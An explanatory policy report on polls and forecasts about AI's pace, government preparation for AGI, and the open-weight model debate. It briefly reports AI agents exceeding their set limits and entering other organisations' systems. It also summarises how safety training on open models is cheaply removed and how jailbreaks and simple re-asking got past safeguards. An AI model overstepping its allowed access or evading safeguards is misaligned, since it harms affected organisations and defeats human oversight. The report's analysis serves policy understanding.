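The pollsters asked different questions. Fox News asked about the use of AI, so a parent who dislikes chatbots in schools could answer "too quickly" without having an opinion about frontier models. AP-NORC and The Economist asked people to judge AI's pace, while CBS and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do. Someone might think AI is moving too fast but still oppose a slowdown, for example because they expect Chinese companies to carry on.

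CBS got the lowest figure and Quinnipiac the highest, less than two weeks apart. Their margins of error were 2.5 and 3.5 points, which for the difference between them combine to:

√(2.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.3 points

Chance therefore can't explain a 22-point gap, but the wording might. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both cautious answers, which gave people a reason to choose them and made stopping sound temporary. In that poll, 30% chose to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, which gave no reason for any answer.

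The CBS poll is the better guide to what people want when nobody suggests a reason to them. It found that 43% wanted companies to slow down, 37% wanted them to keep the current pace and 7% wanted them to speed up. Support for slowing or stopping was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 41% among Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but it also finds optimism about scientific advances.

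In the AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the pace of AI was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, while 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Two thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

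In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose a careful approach to AI that manages risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, which two in ten preferred. However, "careful" is an easy word to agree with. Voters were much less united on who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

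Campaign groups also commission polls. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette. The poll reports a weighted sample of 2,000 adults, about as large as AP-NORC's, and a margin of error of 2.2 points. That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the effect of a sponsor's choice of questions. The CBS and Quinnipiac results suggest how much wording can matter even when no campaign is involved.

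All these polls are American, so they can't show what people in Europe, India or China want.

### Slower forecasts, less enthusiasm

The LEAP panel asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The first three rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's April–May 2026 survey. The last row comes from the next survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

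| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on the US over 20 years be somewhat or very positive? (share saying yes) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Will AI make people better at solving problems? (share saying yes) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
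| How likely is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public also gave lower forecasts in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 and to assist with 10% of American work hours. The median expert expected 75% and 18%. GPT-6 Astra has already beaten both FrontierMath forecasts, on a harder tier than the ones the panel was asked about, so the public's forecast was further off. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

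The public may be less positive about AI than LEAP suggests. In April 2025, Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, close to LEAP's 57.5%. But only 17% of the public did, compared with 42% in LEAP.

Part of the difference may come from the answer options. Pew let people say that the effects would be equally good and bad, and 33% of the public did. For that option to explain the whole gap, about three quarters of those people would have to lean positive when they couldn't choose it. But 23% of Pew's experts chose it too, and a similar lean among them would have raised LEAP's expert figure to over 70%. A more likely reason is that LEAP's public includes people who had already taken part in forecasting studies and may be more interested in technology than most.

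In both comparisons the public is less positive than the experts. The public expects slower progress than experts do, yet most Americans want AI slowed or think it is moving too fast. Public respondents in LEAP also think a major AI-driven disaster is less likely than experts do, so greater fear of catastrophe doesn't obviously explain why people want a slower pace.

Many common worries don't depend on AGI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, found that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities think it will put their personal information at risk. A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks within ten years has a reason to want slower development, whether or not AI ever does original science. People also judge AI's speed against their own expectations, and a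 slight majority in the Quinnipiac poll said it was developing faster than they had expected.

The two findings come from different people, however. LEAP asked for forecasts and the pollsters asked about pace, so nobody knows how many individuals hold both views. If LEAP's public is typical, half of Americans expected a FrontierMath score of 50% or less, and 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The smallest possible overlap is:

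50% + 64% − 100% = 14%

At least one in seven Americans would then hold both views, and as many as one in two could. The people who most want a slowdown might still be the ones who expect the fastest progress. The 64% therefore isn't evidence that the public thinks AGI is near.

### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed about 350 foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR published the main results in July under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". Only 5% of the experts expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI.

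Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, describe the 5% as people who believe institutions are keeping pace now. But the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asks how well institutions "in different countries" will "have kept pace with AI capabilities" by 2035. Respondents were therefore making a forecast, and each had to give a single answer for countries with large regulators and countries with almost none.

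The 5% represents only about 12 people out of roughly 240, because the question was in the third section and 119 of the 362 respondents answered only the first two. The other 95% did not all predict failure, since one of the five answers was "neither lagging nor keeping pace", but very few of these experts were optimistic. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be closer to fragmented than to coherent in 2035.

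More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought a binding treaty would. They rated seven possible events separately. CFR's summary says that more than 70% consider an accident the most likely trigger for change, but the survey didn't ask respondents which event was most likely.

CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. Answers to one question differed by age, with 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expecting the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The overall figure of 46% therefore depends on how many older people replied.

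CFR told respondents to think of frontier AI as "a moving target", meaning whatever the most advanced systems can do at the time, and did not ask when AGI would arrive. The respondents' pessimism about institutions doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, and much of the public seems to share it. Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

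### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, did ask about dates. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The median forecast for "AGI-like" systems, defined as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035.

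Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite two forecasts, the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar. But LEAP's superforecasters gave a conditional date of 2047. LEAP's requirements on cost and availability could explain some of the difference, but probably not 15 years.

The choice of respondents may explain more. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It acknowledges that the sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue, and 85% of respondents worked on AI's risks or opportunities. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in the project, which is a reason to read the questions closely. But two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute,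 and the report describes its methods and limits in detail.

Respondents disagreed much more about the dangers of AI than about when AGI would arrive. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. About a quarter thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

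According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The majority was 61% of them, or about 34 people, which is 31% of everyone surveyed. Of those asked for an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

Many respondents worried more about slow institutions than about any particular AI system. They most often named speed of response as the gap in America's defences (59%), and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." A few rejected AGI as a basis for policy, arguing that governments can improve their use of AI and their safeguards without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

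### How the debate changed from July to October

The IST survey closed on 15 July 2026. Over the following weeks, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had gone beyond the limits set for them and entered other organisations' systems. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, members of Congress responded by asking OpenAI for a briefing, a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it.

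In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible company. The resignation drew wide coverage, including *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME feature on the industry's growing alarm (Perrigo, 2026). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and President Trump rejected the idea. Four of the five polls that Hendrix compares took place after this, between 16 September and 5 October.

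Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before these events. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, the same figure as in October.

The larger change was in the gap between the parties, which grew from five points to 23. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the figures were 82% and 59%. Independents rose from 59% to 74%. The October figures cover registered voters and the earlier ones all adults, which may account for some of the change. The poll can't show why Republicans moved the other way, though by then Trump had opposed a slowdown and, according to Hendrix, Democrats were attacking his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign.

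## What institutions could prepare, and when they would have to start

Few specialists expect institutions to keep up with AI, partly because a new agency, treaty or benefits system can take years to set up. Governments therefore have to decide when to start preparing without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### Planning without an agreed date

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. His median date for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He compares the situation to a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The volcano will probably stay quiet, but the town still needs an evacuation plan. Waiting for experts to agree won't help either, because they may not agree until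 transformative AI is almost here.

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend planning for AGI the same way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their April review for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and the human authors directed and checked the work. It advises planners to pick futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and then to look for measures that work reasonably well in most of them.

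One way to judge whether a measure is worth its cost is to estimate the harm it would prevent:

Expected benefit = chance of the harm × share of it the measure prevents × size of the harm

Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster has a 20% chance of happening, the expected benefit is $2 billion and the programme is worth having. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected benefit is only $20 million.

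Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, but AI has no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind the policies are wrong.

That is a good rule for choosing what to do first, but a government that followed only that rule would never pay for an expensive measure that matters only if AGI comes soon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls it a mistake to choose the plan with the least regret rather than the one with the most impact.

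### Counting back from a date

The latest a government can start is:

Latest start = year the measure must work − years it takes to set up

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If a new agency takes eight years to build, the government would have to start by 2031 to have it ready by 2039. If the government waited until 2042, the agency wouldn't be ready until 2050, and there would be about a 40% chance that AGI arrived first.

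If the chance of AGI by 2029 is 50%, which is close to Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast, the same agency would have had to start in 2021. The table applies both dates to several measures, using rough assumptions about cost and lead time.

| Measure | Cost | Assumed lead time | Useful if AGI is far off? | Latest start for 2039 | Latest start for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan with regular exercises | Low | 1 year | Yes | 2038 | 2028 |
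| Access to the best AI models for officials | Low | 1 year | Yes | 2038 | 2028 |
| National system for reporting AI incidents | Low | 2 years | Yes | 2037 | 2027 |
| Stronger cyber defences for hospitals and power grids | High | 5 years | Yes | 2034 | 2024 |
| Expanded income support and retraining | High | 5 years | Yes | 2034 | 2024 |
| Large public agency for testing models | Medium | 8 years | Mostly | 2031 | 2021 |
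| Treaty with inspections | Medium | 10 years | Partly | 2029 | 2019 |

As of December 2026, the last four measures can no longer be ready for 2029, and work on the reporting system would have to start almost immediately.

But a 50% chance of AGI by 2029 leaves a 50% chance that it comes later or never. Ord splits an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which had a median of 2030, into US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. An agency that takes eight years to build, begun in January 2027, would be complete in January 2035, halfway through the third of those terms. On that forecast, the chance that it would be ready before AGI is between 24% and 37%. So even someone who expects AGI very soon could reasonably want to start building it.

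Many institutions are also useful before they are complete. In its first year, a testing agency with 20 good staff can examine a model, so a government worried that AGI could arrive in 2029 could hire testers first and open regional offices later.

Institutions may also need to count back from a date earlier than AGI's arrival, since weaker systems can do serious damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050. If one happens, they gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives about a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so defences may have to be ready well before 2039.

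### Risk in slow and fast worlds

The same survey asked about a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for two different futures:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute says the risk differs roughly fivefold between the two, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the difference is about twelvefold, though both probabilities are small.

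Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to fast progress leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. If they are right, preparing earlier should remove some of the extra risk. But AI is also far more capable in the rapid scenario, and the survey can't separate the danger of less time from the danger of stronger AI.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of these risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they judged that only five risks would exceed 10%.

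The drop from 18 to five suggests that these experts think ordinary precautions would help a lot. It doesn't show how much, because a fall from 11% to 9% removes a risk from the count just as a fall from 40% to 1% does. The participants also specialise in AI risk, so they may be more worried than other researchers.

### Measures that help in either case

Narayanan and Kapoor think people with very different views of AI should be able to agree on three groups of "no regret" policies. The first protects things that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge through research on risks, technical expertise in government, and openness from AI developers. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

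They also propose a fourth group of policies, which includes encouraging competition and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

All four groups are meant to increase resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as the capacity to adapt. For example, a hospital that can restore its patient records from an offline copy within a day can recover from an attack by an AI agent or an ordinary criminal, and from a botched software update.

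Cybersecurity is Kapoor and Narayanan's main example. After worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at sending out fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have become important tools for defenders.

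*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that AI may again give attackers the advantage for a time. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are the most exposed. The paper calls for trusted experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in these organisations' systems, and for rewards for people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, it suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

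Getting governments to build resilience is difficult because it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to change how they work. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan say this helps explain why American governments have done so little. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, but that could take longer than any measure in the table.

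### Commitments without a date

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains an idea he helped develop. An AI company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would have to stop users from getting that help and keep terrorists from stealing the model.

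People can accept this without agreeing on a date. Ben, who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035, might expect the protections to take effect soon. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability will never appear can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are hard to design. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model, give others only a search engine, and see who succeeds in making a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks or ask the model questions about biology. These tasks are easier than the real one, so a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

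Anthropic ran into this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted in September 2023 and built on if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In May 2025, 20 months after adopting the policy, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

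The required protections can also take too long to put in place. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing development or taking a step with a similar effect. An earlier RAND report, which Anthropic cites, describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

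Anthropic therefore changed its policy in February. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on. Karnofsky, who led the change, says binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected. A critic could answer that a promise is of little use if a company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

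If-then commitments avoid the argument about dates, but protections still take time to build. If one takes five years, work on it has to start five years before the dangerous ability appears, which again requires a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues would use triggers more loosely, as signals to reconsider a plan. One of their examples is AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. The eleven-day Fermat project may already have met this test, since the same work would have taken a person far longer. But it may not count, because the task was mathematics and the result could be checked perfectly. Sarma and colleagues expect such disputes, so they advise against triggers that set off an automatic response.

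### Using the time before an ability spreads

A new AI ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later in cheap ones that anyone can use. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

In cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the time to help infrastructure operators improve their defences, build the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In health, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. They could also lengthen the buffer by slightly delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it earlier.

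The buffer may now be too short for most of this work. Toner wrote that openly available models would take months or years to catch up, but by May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the lag at a few months at most. In that time, a government could hand out masks it had already stockpiled or send an urgent software repair through a system that already worked, but nobody could rebuild the defences of every hospital. Longer jobs have to begin before the buffer does, which makes Toner's point about better forecasting especially important.

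Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive within a few years. The strategy also deals only with people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Income support and retraining

A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists. But AI that could replace accountants harms them only when employers start using it, and the harm shows up in employment and wages. Sarma and colleagues therefore think governments can wait for measurable economic effects before activating support for workers.

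Governments have to create support for displaced workers before job losses begin, because larger unemployment benefits, retraining places, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years to legislate and set up. If job losses began in 2031 and a new programme took five years, the first payments would arrive in 2036. But if the law already provided for higher payments whenever unemployment in an occupation passed a set level, they could begin within months. This would work like an if-then commitment, but with a trigger that statistical agencies already know how to measure.

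Retraining helps only if there are other jobs to train for. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly took over a wide range of office work, comparable jobs might not appear in time. In that case, income support would matter more than retraining. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much slower change, also favour stronger safety nets, partly to reduce public anxiety about AI. They suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which they think AI has already harmed.

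### What can't wait for a superintelligence

Someone who expects superintelligence soon might see little point in most of this work. They might reason that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over whatever else people have planned, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems better than people could. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse answer this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), though they accept it for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster.

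But some dangers would arise before AI could help with them. A small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance. Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and smarter advisers may not speed up the negotiations much. Countries also choose their leaders in advance. If AGI arrives in 2029, the winner of the November 2028 American presidential election will be president for most of that year.

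Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. If the value of a share x is √x, for instance:

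Guaranteed fifth: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

One-in-five chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

The guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much. But once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share, so the agreement would be worth little unless the loser could still enforce it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest quicker and cheaper steps. Governments could change their purchasing rules and begin training staff, because in 2025 American and British officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best public AI models. Governments could also agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, so that they don't miss it if it comes as a series of modest advances. Developers could decide what an AI system should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution. These steps would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, whereas an agreement on who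 may settle other star systems would not be needed for a long time.

### Whether preparation neglects present harms

Governments that devote money and skilled staff to AGI cannot use them for problems people have now. Sarma and colleagues take this objection seriously. They add that hasty rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made. An argument from catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of spending, since further precautions are always possible.

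The usual reply is that many of the same measures deal with both kinds of harm. Better hospital security protects patients from today's criminals, and disease monitoring would help in a natural pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but think it would be a serious mistake to relabel old problems as AI risks and then concentrate on the parts specific to AI. A government would make this mistake if it paid to stop chatbots from discussing viruses, but not to track dangerous materials.

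The reply doesn't cover every measure. Protecting a model from foreign spies doesn't help someone who has lost their benefits because of a faulty algorithm, and a public tester who spends a month studying weapons risks can't spend that month checking the benefits software. Governments have to choose between measures like these, and the date of AGI matters more to that choice. One useful way to check any proposal is to ask what it would achieve by the end of next year if AGI never came.

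### What governments have built

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both evaluate AI models. Sarma and colleagues list them with METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND as organisations that do parts of this work outside the AI companies, and they want governments and charities to prioritise expanding it. Two countries therefore already have the beginnings of the public testing agency in the table.

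Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to show them. Even METR could not publish most of the key evidence from its investigation inside Anthropic. A government that wanted to know whether an intelligence explosion was starting would need regular access to such evidence from every leading company.

Anthropic says that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Company frameworks like its own helped shape these requirements. The requirements make companies explain their precautions, but they don't by themselves give governments staff who can check whether the precautions work.

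The American federal government had done less. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They noted that many industries were starting to work on cyber defence but called the government's record on resilience underwhelming.

Governments can act quickly when they want to. On 12 June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An order like that takes effect much faster than a government can set up a new agency. But it came after Anthropic had released the models, and it did not make hospitals or power grids harder to attack.

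If LEAP's experts are right that AGI will arrive in 2039, governments probably still have time to build the institutions they lack, since an eight-year project begun in 2027 would be ready four years earlier. If AGI arrives in 2029, governments will have to manage with the institutions they have now and whatever they can add in about two years.

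## How timelines shape the argument about open models

Nobody can take back an AI model once its weights (the numbers that determine its answers) are public, whereas a government can repeal a law or close an agency that turns out badly. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while users of a closed model send their questions to the developer's computers. The risk of publishing weights depends on what the model can do and how well prepared everyone else is, so the argument about open models depends partly on how fast people expect AI to advance. But someone who expects AGI soon can have good reasons to want either more openness or less.

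### What a release allows

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. People can copy the model onto private computers and remove its safeguards there.

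A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and a user who has the weights can undo this with a little more training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that did so. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and in another, about a hundred training examples were enough.

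Getting an open model to help with dangerous tasks often takes little effort. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again.

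Closed models have weaknesses too. The MAIAM paper also cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through a service that lets customers retrain it. But the developer can shut down that service, while nobody can stop people from retraining a model whose weights are on their own computers.

### The case for openness

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or retire the model without warning. Researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. The AISI team that studies how models work relies partly on published weights.

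Open models also compete on price. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network. A full-length run cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Low prices help small firms and universities, but also criminals.

The political argument for open models is that a few companies shouldn't control a technology everyone may come to depend on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that open models decentralise power, and that keeping some models closed might concentrate a large amount of power or seriously hinder open science. Openness also protects national autonomy. The American government's June order cutting off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models could not have worked if they had already downloaded the models.

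Supporters also expect open models to strengthen defence. A company's programme to give trusted security experts access to its model may never reach a small water utility, but the utility's contractor can download an open model and search the utility's systems for flaws without asking permission. Thousands of people doing this may find flaws that a selected group would miss.

This case is strong for most models, but publishing weights doesn't provide all the benefits. Developers often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can test a model but can't trace where its behaviour came from. The largest models also need expensive chips, so many people who could legally run one still depend on a company that rents out computers.

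### The case for restriction

The best argument for restricting open models is that a few abilities could do serious harm in the wrong hands, safeguards on published weights don't last, and a mistaken release can't be undone. Because this argument concerns only a few abilities, someone can accept it and still want most models to be open.

Hacking is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete attacks by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and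 never worked against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but AISI and SaferAI also found that safeguards on other open models did little.

An experiment at Epoch AI shows how an attacker might use such a model. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to find the flaws they repaired. It then produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

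Criminals are already using open models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without the model.

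GLM-5.3 has also been a test of the warnings. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued a few weeks after its release that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. Hacking would have accelerated, but not suddenly changed in kind. Then came "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument, but nervously, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for what is coming. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the people who disclose flaws are often defenders. The autumn's events therefore fit Lambert's acceleration better than a collapse, but GLM-5.3 had been public for only about two months when Lambert wrote the piece.

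### Marginal risk

The dispute predates all of these models. In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. They suggested that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in February 2024 that most studies of the danger asked the wrong question. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine explains it just as well. What matters is marginal risk:

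Marginal risk = risk if the model is released − risk if it is not

To estimate the risk an open model adds, they proposed identifying a specific threat, then asking how much of that threat already exists and how well current defences deal with it. Researchers need those answers before they can judge what the model adds and how hard the addition would be to defend against. Most of the research they reviewed had skipped some of these steps. In their own example, they judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the models too.

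The American government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the ability to monitor models and to act if the evidence changed. By January 2025 there was broad agreement that marginal risk was the right test, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international group of experts wrote for governments.

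The test has a weakness when models improve quickly. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk has grown by:

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem that small marginal risks add up. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would solve this, but the newest developer would then take the blame for risks that earlier developers created.

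The choice of comparison also matters because an ability can exist without being available to criminals. Mythos Preview existed when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but criminals couldn't use it. For them, the right comparison is with the best model available without supervision, which was much weaker.

### How far behind open models are

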